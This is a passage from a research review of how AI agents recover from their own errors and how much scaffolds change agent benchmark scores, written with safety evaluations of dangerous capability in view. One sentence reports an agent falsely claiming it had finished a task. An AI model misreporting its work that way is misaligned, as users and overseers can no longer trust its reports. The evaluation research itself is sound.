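The restart experiments partly support the claim that an evaluator can measure self-correction without a full scaffold. Evaluators can score recovery separately from task success, and the two measures give clearly different results. But the agent still needs tools, a memory and a set of permitted actions, and each of these can change the score. CUA-Recovery also ran each model in its own scaffold (GPT 5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code), so its results don't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

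The claim that self-correction is one ability has less support. One rough check is to rank the ten open-weight models in SecondChance by how many errors they corrected with a plan. The rank correlation is about 0.84 between BFCL and AppWorld, 0.51 between τ²-bench and AppWorld, and 0.29 between τ²-bench and BFCL. For example, Gemma-4-31B corrected 11 errors on BFCL but two on τ²-bench, while Llama-3.3-70B corrected four on BFCL and ten on τ²-bench. These counts are small, and the plan already contained a description of what was wrong. Without a plan, the open-weight models corrected too few errors to rank.

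Recovery also seems to be partly separate from skill at ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples of agents continuing from a mistake to a successful finish. From a clean start, the trained model completed 24.5% of tasks on the related benchmark, compared with 66.9% for Kimi-K3. But when both models continued from immediately after Kimi-K3's mistakes, the trained model completed 16.6% of cases and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of cases, since Kimi-K3 had failed all of them in its original run.

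The training experiment also gives some evidence that better recovery improves whole-task performance. From a clean start, the model completed 9.2% of tasks before training, 13.8% after training on successful runs of the same workflows, and 24.5% after the same amount of training on recoveries. However, the recovery examples, some of which came from a teacher model, may also have taught other useful habits, such as checking data before acting. Even after training on recoveries, the model fully completed only 1.9% of the cases that started from mistakes the original model had made.

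A control experiment in SecondChance gives the most direct result on the proposal's claim about scaffolding. On 18 BFCL checkpoints, the researchers undid the error themselves and let ten models continue. Task success was 44.4 percentage points higher than when the models continued unaided with the error in place. This difference estimates how much a scaffold that reliably reversed such mistakes could help models that almost never corrected them unaided. A developer would therefore have been wrong to take these models' low self-correction score as reassurance.

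The control starts from an error that the researchers chose in advance. To estimate the gain in ordinary use, an evaluator would also need to know how often agents make such errors and how often they repair them without help. None of these benchmarks can be used to estimate those rates, because their cases were chosen to give agents something to repair.

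## Mistakes and recoveries in recorded agent runs

Researchers can study recordings of complete runs to learn how often agents make and correct mistakes in ordinary use. Annotators mark the step where each error began, and any steps where the agent showed that it had noticed the error or corrected it. Nobody plants an error or restarts the agent, so every mistake is the agent's own and occurs in its own history. The drawback is that each agent faces a different set of errors.

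### The ReInBench dataset

Duan and colleagues built the ReInBench dataset from existing recordings of agents on two benchmarks. Three models worked on desktop tasks from OSWorld, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, and GPT-5 worked on web tasks in the SeeAct scaffold. The 1,259 runs contain 1,403 marked errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (51.7%). In one run, an agent looking up flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

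Two models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the runs without seeing each other's labels. Three researchers then checked every label by hand. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. They counted an error as recovered only if later evidence in the run met a criterion written for that error. The researchers could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree with the models. They could also easily have overlooked an error that both models missed.

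The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Errors per run | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| All desktop runs | 986 | 1,202 | 54.8% | 1.22 | 0.55 |
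| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were run on different tasks with different scaffolds, so GPT-5's low rate doesn't show that it is worse at recovery. The web recordings also had no screenshots, so the annotators may have been unable to confirm some repairs.

Most recoveries were quick. The median was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents usually noticed an error after about one step, not counting the 172 recoveries in which they never visibly noticed it.

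### Comparing models that make different errors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unrepaired errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made 48% fewer errors per run and left a 37% smaller share of them unrepaired, so making fewer errors contributed somewhat more to the improvement than better recovery did. Recovery's contribution was still substantial, which fits METR's view that adapting to mistakes has helped agents complete longer tasks. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired because it made fewer errors.

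As with review prompts, a model's recovery rate depends on which errors it makes. Suppose a model makes 100 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and repairs 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. Its overall recovery rate is 60%. A better model might repair 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, but make only 10 easy errors and the same 50 hard ones. Its overall rate would be 40%, although it is better at repairing both kinds.

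Comparing models only on tasks where they all made errors reduces the bias that comes from each model making errors on different tasks. On the tasks where all three desktop models made errors, the recovery rate was 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's rate was eight points lower than its rate across all the tasks where it made errors, while the other two barely changed, so Kimi's higher overall rate was partly due to which tasks it made errors on. Some bias remains because models can make different errors on the same task. For example, one may click the wrong button while another misreads the instructions.

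The models also often recovered on different tasks. Duan and colleagues found that, of the shared tasks on which at least one model recovered from all its errors, only one model did so on 52.9% and all three did so on 7.8%. This is some evidence against a single, stable ability to recover, but chance could explain much of the result because the comparison uses one run per model and task.

The scaffold can also affect the rate. Built-in retries count as self-recovery, so software that automatically repeated failed clicks would raise the rate without any change to the model. An agent that stops early or reaches its step limit has less time to repair its mistakes.

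### Later errors and task completion

Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. They paired each recovered error with every error that began later in the same run, giving 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type and 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. In the same-type pairs where the agent recovered from both errors, the second recovery took no longer than the first 79.4% of the time.

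The researchers suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. The same result could arise without learning, because some types of error are easier to fix. An agent that keeps clicking slightly off target may recover every time because the mistake is obvious. The pairing also gives more weight to runs with many errors, since six recovered errors in sequence produce 15 pairs. A better test would compare errors that followed a successful repair with errors of the same type that followed a failed one.

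Recovery was also associated with task completion. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every marked error, compared with 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Partial recovery did no better than none, but the partial group probably includes more of the difficult runs, since a run needs at least two errors to count as partial recovery and a run with no recovery may contain only one.

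Differences in task difficulty could also explain part of the gap between 60.0% and 20.6%, since easier tasks make both recovery and completion more likely. The control experiment in SecondChance is better evidence that repairs cause success, because the researchers undid the errors themselves and task success rose.

### Predicting recovery

If some errors are much easier to recover from than others, it should be possible to predict the outcome when the error occurs. Duan and colleagues tested this with a method called ReCoF, which combines classifiers trained on past runs with a language model's judgement. It receives the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. The published scores imply how often a program would be right if it always predicted recovery:

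| Model that made the error | Test errors | Always predicting recovery | ReCoF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 55.8% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 63.5% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55 | 67.3% | 77.1% |

ReCoF's predictions are moderately accurate, which supports the idea that recovery depends on the particular error as well as the model. A scaffold could use such predictions to intervene only when an agent is likely to stay stuck, but Duan and colleagues did not test whether this would improve task completion. ReCoF also missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that the agents failed to repair, and the researchers specified which step contained the error. A working scaffold would have to find that step first.

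### Root causes in failed runs

Some datasets include only failed runs and mark the mistake that caused each failure. *AgentDebug* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentErrorBench, which classifies errors by whether they arise in the agent's memory, reflection, planning, actions or surrounding system. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection, which has 100 runs from simulated household tasks, 50 from general assistant tasks and 50 from online shopping. It defines the critical error as the earliest step where a correct action, with everything before it unchanged, could have turned the failure into a success.

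Zhu and colleagues' software looks for the root cause of a failed run and writes corrective feedback for the agent's next attempt. This raised task success by up to 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%. Qi and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.8% from a similar procedure. These results measure how well agents use outside advice on a new attempt, when the damage from the first attempt is gone. The agent could also succeed by luck on a second attempt, so the effect of the advice is only the gain over a retry without it.

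Giving this advice automatically is hard because language models are poor at finding the critical step. When Qi and colleagues asked seven recent models directly, the models identified the exact step in only 9–19% of the household runs, 20–35% of the assistant runs and 14–32% of the shopping runs. People can also disagree: on a new set of failed runs, three annotators agreed almost perfectly about customer-service tasks (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well about long coding tasks (0.67).

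Failed runs can also contain many successful repairs. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs, and the annotators found 381, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run was critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), 104 persisted to the end, and 22 went unrepaired but did no harm. An agent might, for example, count four search results as two when nothing later depends on the number.

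If the agents repaired none of the 50 critical errors, they repaired 53.8% of all the errors, close to ReInBench's 51.7%. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because ReInBench has only 1.1 errors per run. The runs differ in length and outcome, and Qi and colleagues' annotators probably also counted smaller slips. If agents fixed many of these on the next step, counting them raises the recovery rate without any change in the agents' behaviour.

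### Why restarted agents recover less often

Recovery rates above 50% seem hard to reconcile with the restart experiments. In SecondChance, the best model corrected 21% of errors without help, and the 12 models averaged 2%. In CUA-Recovery, no agent fully completed more than 25.5% of cases at any restart point. The difference can't be due to weaker models, since CUA-Recovery tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than any model whose runs are in ReInBench.

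Much of the gap with CUA-Recovery arises because the two studies selected different errors. Hu and colleagues included only mistakes that the agent had failed to undo, which would exclude the 205 repaired errors in Qi and colleagues' sample.

This doesn't explain the low rate in SecondChance, because Dokme and colleagues chose errors regardless of whether a model later recovered. But the errors in SecondChance usually produce no warning, while many in ReInBench seem to become visible almost immediately, as when text appears in the wrong field.

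Hu and colleagues found that errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. Of the errors that became explicit, 60% did so only at the final step. In one run, Kimi-K3 failed to open a user's order history at step 3, but the mistake became apparent only at step 43, when it falsely reported that it had finished. They also restarted agents at or before the step where the error had become explicit in the original run, so the agents usually had to find the problem before anything on the screen made it obvious.

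Observational recovery rates may also be too high because annotators can miss silent errors. In ReInBench, agents failed 40% of the tasks on which they had recovered from every marked error. Some may have run out of steps, but others probably made mistakes that nobody marked. An apparent repair can also be incomplete. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that a screen can look the same as it did before an error while a hidden configuration file remains changed. They check for this by replaying the remaining actions of a successful run and seeing whether the task still succeeds.

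Inherited histories probably matter less, since the agents in CUA-Recovery resumed their own runs and still did badly.

Some comparisons depend on how success is defined. ReInBench counts a local repair even if the agent never finishes the task, while CUA-Recovery's completion rate requires the whole task to be right. SecondChance scores correction separately from task completion and still reports a low rate, so a stricter standard explains little of the gap between its rate and higher ones.

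The most likely explanation is that agents repair many of the errors that their environment exposes and few of those that stay hidden. Suppose 60% of an agent's errors are visible, and it repairs 85% of those but only 5% of the rest. Its overall recovery rate would be 53%, close to the observational figures, while its rate on a benchmark of hidden errors would be 5%. A scaffold that made every error visible could raise the overall rate to as much as 85%, provided the hidden errors were as easy to fix as the visible ones once exposed.

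No study has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could take a random sample of errors from recorded runs, including those the agent later repaired, and note when each became visible. They could then restart the same agent just after each error and score local repairs the same way in the original and restarted runs. If recovery rates still differed for equally visible errors, the restart itself would be affecting the result.

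## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Hubinger's proposal works only if a self-correction score predicts how much a better scaffold would improve a model's results. To check this, experimenters first have to measure the improvement. They usually run each of several models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks. If the time limits are also the same, a difference between two of a model's scores comes from the scaffold or from chance.

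### Dividing up the variation in scores

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. For each run, they averaged a model's results over the tasks and measured how far this average lay from the overall mean. They then split the sum of the squared distances (SS) into four parts:

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(scaffold) + SS(interaction) + SS(chance)

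The model part reflects how each model does on average across all the scaffolds, and the scaffold part how each scaffold does across all the models. The interaction reflects scaffolds that suit some models better than others. Chance is the difference between repeated runs of the same pairing. The scores in this example are invented:

| Model | Minimal scaffold, two runs | Scaffold that runs tests, two runs | Average gain |
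|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38%, 42% | 68%, 72% | 30 points |
| B | 58%, 62% | 68%, 72% | 10 points |

The overall mean of the eight scores is 60%. The models average 55% and 65%, each 5 points from that mean, so the model part of the variation is 8 × 5² = 200. The scaffolds average 50% and 70%, each 10 points from the mean, so the scaffold part is 8 × 10² = 800. If the two effects added up, model A would score 45% in the minimal scaffold, but it averages 40%. Every pairing differs from its expected score by 5 points, so the interaction is also 200. Each run differs from its pairing's average by 2 points, which adds 8 × 2² = 32 for chance. The scaffold therefore accounts for 65% of the total of 1,232, the model and the interaction for 16% each, and chance for 3%.

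The interaction between model and scaffold matters most for Hubinger's proposal. If it were zero, every model would gain the same amount from a better scaffold, so an evaluator could measure that gain on one model and apply it to the rest. A self-correction score is useful only if models gain different amounts and the score predicts which ones gain more.

The percentages also depend on which models the experimenter picks. Suppose a much weaker model replaces model B and averages 5% in the minimal scaffold and 35% in the other. Both models now gain 30 points from the change of scaffold, up from an average of 20, but the scaffold's share falls from 65% to 42% because the models' scores are further apart.

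### Decisions that the scaffold makes

A benchmark can also produce scores that depend on almost nothing in the model. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to fetch every page of a set of trade records from a simulated data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

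In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found two causes. The scaffold handled the retries, pages, duplicates and submission itself, so the model had little influence on the outcome. The scorer checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report but did not compare the submitted records with the true ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

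The researchers then let the model make those decisions and scored its submission against the true records. Scores for eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. In a smaller experiment with seven models, neither change was enough alone. When the scaffold still made the decisions, all the models submitted identical records, so they all received full marks when scored against the true records. When the models made the decisions but the old scorer was used, Llama scored 0.523 for submissions that scored 0 against the true records.

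Part of this spread comes from whether the models could write out the full set of records, which is separate from handling errors. The two models that scored 0 failed at this step. Llama had retrieved about 83% of the records in an easier version of the test, but submitted nothing when it had to do everything itself.

GPT-4o's results are more relevant to self-correction. On the task with duplicate records, it sometimes got everything right and sometimes scored 0. In 30 more runs, success depended entirely on how it responded to its off-by-one error of requesting page 0. It tried a different page number in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failures. The original scaffold fetched the pages itself, so this difference did not appear.

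Zhang, Motaali and colleagues use the audit to derive a rule for interpreting scores. A benchmark's claim to measure certain decisions is justified only if its scaffold leaves all of those decisions to the model. Otherwise, the tester can either return the missing decisions to the model or present the score as a result for the whole system.

The rule helps check any isolated test of self-correction. If a coding agent's scaffold pastes test failures into the prompt, a good score is evidence that the model can repair errors, but not that it would have noticed them on its own. UndoBench's simple-retry results likewise describe the whole system, since scaffold code seems to have made most of the retries.

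### A narrow test that measured nothing

An evaluator might respond by isolating the recovery decision so that it is the only one the model makes. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried this with a version of ComtradeBench in which the scaffold handled the pages and the final file, and the model only chose whether to retry or skip each failed request.

In 120 runs with three models, no model chose to skip. The agents retrieved about 83% of the records with every model because of how the simulated service handled duplicates. The score therefore didn't depend on the models' decisions, and more runs would not have helped. The researchers add a second condition to their rule, requiring that the model's choices vary and that different choices lead to different results.

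The researchers then limited the number of requests, which gave the models a reason to skip, and they skipped in 38 of 120 runs. All three models did worse when the limit tightened partway through a task. But a script that always retried lost more than the models did, so most of the loss came from the limit itself. The researchers recommend running fixed rules, such as "always retry" and "always skip", before testing any model. If one of these rules does as well as the best model, the test can't distinguish good judgement from habit.

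### How much the scaffold changes scores

Published estimates of the scaffold's effect vary widely. At the high end, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, in the foundation's standard scaffold. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a scaffold with OpenAI's own context-management features, which control how much of the earlier history the model still sees.

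The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in different scaffolds, also shows very large gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites its results on 50 software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. A gap of 34 points is 17 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance. However, one scaffold, SWE-Agent, is specialised for software engineering and the other is general, so the comparison partly measures the value of specialised tools.

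The evidence from τ-bench, where agents help simulated customers, is weaker. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark, and a single model's score differed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds. Each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so this gap is four tasks. They acknowledge that chance could produce differences of about this size.

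Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report a far smaller effect. They ran three open-weight models in three coding scaffolds on 642 software tasks. GLM-5.3's score differed by 0.9 points between its best and worst scaffolds, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. They attribute 0.3% of the variance to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. In Wang and colleagues' medical tasks, the scaffold accounts for 12%, the interaction for another 12%, the model for 58% and chance for 18%.

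Most of the difference between 0.3% and 12% arises because the two studies divided up different variation. Wang and colleagues averaged over the tasks first. Dan and colleagues divided the variation in whether each separate attempt succeeded, so differences in difficulty between tasks accounted for 31.7% and unexplained variation between attempts for 65.0%. Of the remaining 3.3%, about 80% came from the model, 9% from the scaffold and 11% from their interaction. These shares agree fairly well with the equivalent figures for the medical tasks, which are 71%, 15% and 15% when chance is left out.

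The effect of a scaffold also depends on how much room the model has to improve. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95.6% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added much. Inkling had more room, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 21 in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best, a gap of 22 percentage points. All three scaffolds were also reasonably good and let the agent run commands.

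Zhang, Xu and colleagues did nearly the opposite, choosing three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard and building three very different scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the full history and passed on raw error messages. The improved one summarised old steps, organised the error messages and retried failed tools. The full one added self-checking, output validation, detection of repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of 100 software tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

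| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between scaffolds averaged 7.8 times the variance between models. The researchers don't claim that this ratio holds elsewhere, and it would be wrong to expect that, because they chose the models for their similarity. The gain of 8.5 to 13.0 points from the minimal to the full scaffold is more informative.

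Finally, a scaffold feature can only help if the task requires it. Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold in which they could switch off one feature at a time. Switching off the summaries of old history made almost no difference on clinical calculations. On browser tasks, most runs without the summaries exceeded the space available for the history, and the average score fell by 0.39 for Qwen3.6-35B and by 0.17 for GPT-OSS-120B. A similar effect could explain much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3.

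Scaffolds also often changed whether an agent gave an answer at all. On the calculation and retrieval tasks, the share of questions answered differed between scaffolds by up to 0.54. On questions the agent answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. A substantial part of what scaffolds add seems to come from better memory and reminders to submit an answer, and a test of self-correction would probably not predict these gains.

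### Why more tasks do not solve the problem

An evaluator might hope to average out the scaffold's influence by using a larger benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why this often fails. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With an unlimited number of tasks, it approaches a ceiling:

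reliability ceiling = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / number of scaffolds)

If the variance between models equals the variance from the interaction between model and scaffold, testing in two scaffolds limits reliability to 67%, however many tasks the evaluator uses. Testing in eight scaffolds raises the limit to 89%.

On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the estimated reliability of rankings is 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems of model and scaffold, and 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and many models ran in only one of them.

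The same limit applies to an isolated test of self-correction that always uses one minimal scaffold. Its scores may be very repeatable, but the models could still rank differently in another scaffold. Running the test in several small scaffolds would show how much the ranking depends on the scaffold.

### Whether Hubinger was right about small gains

In 2023, Hubinger thought that scaffolding did not generally bring large gains, especially compared with scaling up models. The first part of that view no longer holds in general, because scaffolding has since brought large gains of 8.5 to 13.0 points on software tasks and 37 points on ARC-AGI-3. These results come from much later models, so they don't show that he was wrong about the systems of 2023.

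The comparison with scaling has held up better. Where the models differ widely in ability, as in the medical tasks, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. But in *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), Qwen3-8B with an optimised scaffold scored higher on the HotpotQA question set than Qwen3-32B with the original scaffold, although Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters.

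For a safety decision, however, the evaluator needs to know how far the best scaffold that someone might build would raise this particular model above its tested score, and the scaffold's average share of the variance doesn't measure that. The scaffold explains only 0.3% of the variance in that study, yet an evaluator who had tested Inkling only in its worst scaffold would have underestimated its score on the hardest tasks by 22 points.

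Average scores can also understate what a model could do in a different scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every CORE-Bench task in at least one scaffold, so choosing the best scaffold for each task would give both models a score of 100%. That score overstates what a user could achieve, because nobody knows the best scaffold in advance and the calculation gives every task several attempts.

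Developers increasingly train planning, checking and recovery into the model itself rather than leaving them to the scaffold, as Guo, Hao and colleagues describe in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). A scaffold that prompts a model to check its work may add less once the model does so unprompted. The gain from a given scaffold can therefore shrink from one model generation to the next, while newer scaffolds provide other gains.

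### Which models gain the most

*Beyond the Model* (2026) found that more complex coding scaffolds generally had a smaller advantage over mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified as the models got stronger. If all results followed this pattern, an evaluator could predict the gains from a scaffold using a general capability score.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted the same pattern before running an experiment on general assistant tasks, but the results contradicted it. At the harder of the two levels he reports, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold alone changed its accuracy by as much as 28 points. *The Harness Effect* (2026) also found that stronger models made better use of a more elaborate scaffold. Quality fell in 7 of its 48 comparisons, all with the three smaller models.

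*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) suggests how these results could fit together. Across its models, the gain from an improved scaffold neither rose nor fell steadily with the model's starting pass rate. Weak models gained little because they often failed to use what the scaffold provided or to keep following it. The strongest models gained less because they already solved many of the tasks. As models improve, the gain would then shrink on an easy benchmark and could grow on a hard one. A general capability score therefore doesn't reliably predict the gain, and a self-correction score could improve the prediction.

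How an experimenter defines the gain also matters. *Elicitation or Expansion?* reports that optimising a scaffold can raise an agent's first-attempt success but make it less able to solve the harder problems than it was in the original scaffold. An evaluator concerned about a dangerous capability would care more about those harder problems.

### The direct test of prediction

No published study seems to have directly tested the proposal's third claim by checking, across many models, whether an isolated self-correction score predicts the gain from a better scaffold more accurately than general ability does. Such a study could exist under different terms. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* comes close, but it relates the gain to the starting pass rate, not to self-correction.

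Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured how much three models gained in moving from the improved scaffold to the full one, a step that mostly adds checking and recovery. GLM-5.1 gained 9.0 points, GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 and Kimi K2.6 gained 1.5. A self-correction score would have to predict these differences, but the researchers did not measure self-correction separately, and three models would be far too few to establish a relationship.

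*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in two scaffolds, and recorded every sign of failure and the agent's response. The model initiated 180 of the 192 responses, but the outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold passed on the failure in a form the model could use. In one comparison, one scaffold had a time limit on commands, so Kimi K3 was notified when its command hung, and it recovered. The other scaffold had no limit, so the same hang produced no message.

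This suggests separately measuring how often a model detects and corrects an error unprompted and how often it corrects one after a clear signal. A model that rarely corrects errors unprompted but often does after a signal should gain the most from a scaffold that exposes errors. GPT-5.5 fits this description, since in SecondChance it corrected many errors with a plan but none unaided.

Some evidence also suggests that these scores would add to what a general test shows. Dokme and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 14 to 18 of the 38 τ²-bench tasks at every level of help, but corrected no errors without a plan. With a plan, both it and Gemma-4-31B completed more recoveries than the much larger Qwen3-235B in all three environments.

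A proper test would need about 30 models, and probably more if many come from the same few families. If the correlation between the score and the gain were 0.7, an experimenter would need about 14 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and if it were 0.5, about 29. The larger number is the better guide because noise in the measured gains weakens the observed correlation. With 200 tasks per scaffold and success rates near 50%, each measured gain has a standard error of up to 5 points. If the true gains also varied between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the observed variance would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.7 would look like 0.5.

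The experimenter would first measure each model's correction and false-revision rates, with and without a clear signal, on errors similar to those in the main tasks. General ability should be measured on a separate set of tasks. Otherwise, a model that happened to score 4 points too low in the minimal scaffold would appear both less able and 4 points more improvable, so chance alone would create a relationship between ability and improvement.

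Each model would then run in a minimal scaffold and in versions that each added one feature. One version might return test results, another might make ten independent attempts and keep one that passes, and a third might summarise earlier steps. If the isolated score measures self-correction, it should predict the gain from test results much better than the gain from summaries. If it predicted both equally well, it would probably be measuring general ability. The tasks would have to be hard enough to leave even the best models room to improve.

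The analysis could fit a simple equation to the older models in the sample:

gain = a + b × general ability + d × self-correction score + error

The experimenter would use an equation that includes the self-correction score to predict the gains of newer models, then compare its predictions with those of an equation that leaves the score out. The test uses newer models because an evaluator would use the score to judge models whose gains nobody has measured yet.

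Even if the result were positive, the score's predictions might not be accurate enough for Hubinger's threshold. If the score had a correlation of 0.7 with gains whose standard deviation was 5 points, its predictions would typically be wrong by about 3.6 points. A model with a predicted gain of 5 points could plausibly gain 12. The developer would have to set the threshold low enough that such a model would still be tested in full scaffolds.

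## Costs and uses in capability assessment and safety policy

Testing self-correction separately makes evaluation more tractable only if it takes fewer resources than testing the whole system. The amount required depends mainly on how many errors an evaluator needs and how much work it takes to find and check them.

### How many errors a test needs

To measure a correction rate c to within a margin d at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about n independent errors:

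n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²

To estimate a rate near 50% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs a sample of 385. The evaluator could restart a model from 385 checkpoints or look for errors in complete runs. The ReInBench recordings that Duan and colleagues annotated contain an average of 1.11 errors per run, so collecting 385 errors would take about 346 runs.

An end-to-end success rate near 50% needs an equally large sample, which means 385 runs in one scaffold or 3,080 in eight. The difference in cost comes partly from the length of each attempt. Bang and colleagues gave agents at most 10 steps to recover from an error. In the failed desktop runs that *CUADebug* (2026) analyses, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a limit of 50 steps. With those limits, the tests would compare as follows:

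| What the evaluator measures | Attempts | Most steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate, from restarts | 385 restarts | 3,850 |
| Correction rate, from full runs | 346 runs | 17,300 |
| Task success in one scaffold | 385 runs | 19,250 |
| Task success in eight scaffolds | 3,080 runs | 154,000 |

Ten-step restarts take a fortieth as many steps as testing in eight scaffolds, but this comparison favours the isolated test. Errors in CUA-Recovery stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, so a ten-step restart would often end before the agent could see that anything was wrong. With a limit of 50 steps, the restarts could take as many steps as an end-to-end test in one scaffold.

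The evaluator also has to measure how often the model makes false revisions, and a low rate requires a larger sample. Measuring a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,520 correct steps. Restarting the model from each of these as well brings the isolated test to about 1,900 restarts. At 10 steps each, that is about as many steps as 385 full runs, or an eighth of the number needed for full runs on eight scaffolds.

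Collecting errors from full runs becomes more expensive as models improve. At the error rates in ReInBench, collecting 385 errors would take about 200 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 490 of Kimi K2.5. A model that made one error in every ten runs would need 3,850 runs. Shared checkpoints avoid this problem because every model starts with an error to correct. But a developer that already runs end-to-end tests can annotate the recordings from those tests without paying for new runs.

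### Why related errors need larger samples

The figure of 385 assumes that the outcome of one error tells the evaluator nothing about the next. Errors from the same task often break this assumption, because a task that makes one error hard to repair may do the same for others. If each task supplies m errors and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator needs about:

385 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

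With three errors per task and a correlation of 0.5, the required sample doubles to 770 errors from 257 tasks. Even with an unlimited number of errors per task, the evaluator would need at least 193 tasks.

Dokme and colleagues warn that their 54 repeated runs per model on τ²-bench, which come from only 14 tasks, "are not 54 independent tasks". The same problem affects their BFCL results, where repair plans raised the correction rate by 29.6 points (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 41.6) across 740 pairs of runs from 18 tasks. If the pairs had been independent, the interval would have been about a third as wide. By a rough calculation, the 740 pairs estimate the effect only as precisely as about 60 to 90 independent pairs would.

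Errors within a run also seem to be related. In ReInBench, agents recovered from 56.8% of errors that followed an earlier recovery in the same run, compared with 51.7% of all errors. Runs with at least one error averaged 1.9 errors. If the correlation within a run were 0.5, the evaluator would need just over 500 runs instead of 346.

Each domain also needs its own sample of errors. Measuring the correction rate to within 5 points in each of five domains takes 1,925 independent errors in total, and testing each error with and without a cue such as "Wait" doubles the number of restarts to 3,850.

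### Building and checking the test

Restarts can be cheap to run. Based on Dokme and colleagues' accounts, the repeated runs of three OpenAI models cost about 12 cents each on τ²-bench, including the simulated customer, and 2 cents each on BFCL. At those prices, 385 restarts would cost about $47 on τ²-bench or $7 on BFCL. The models did little or no reasoning, so a more thorough test would cost more, but computing is still unlikely to be the main expense.

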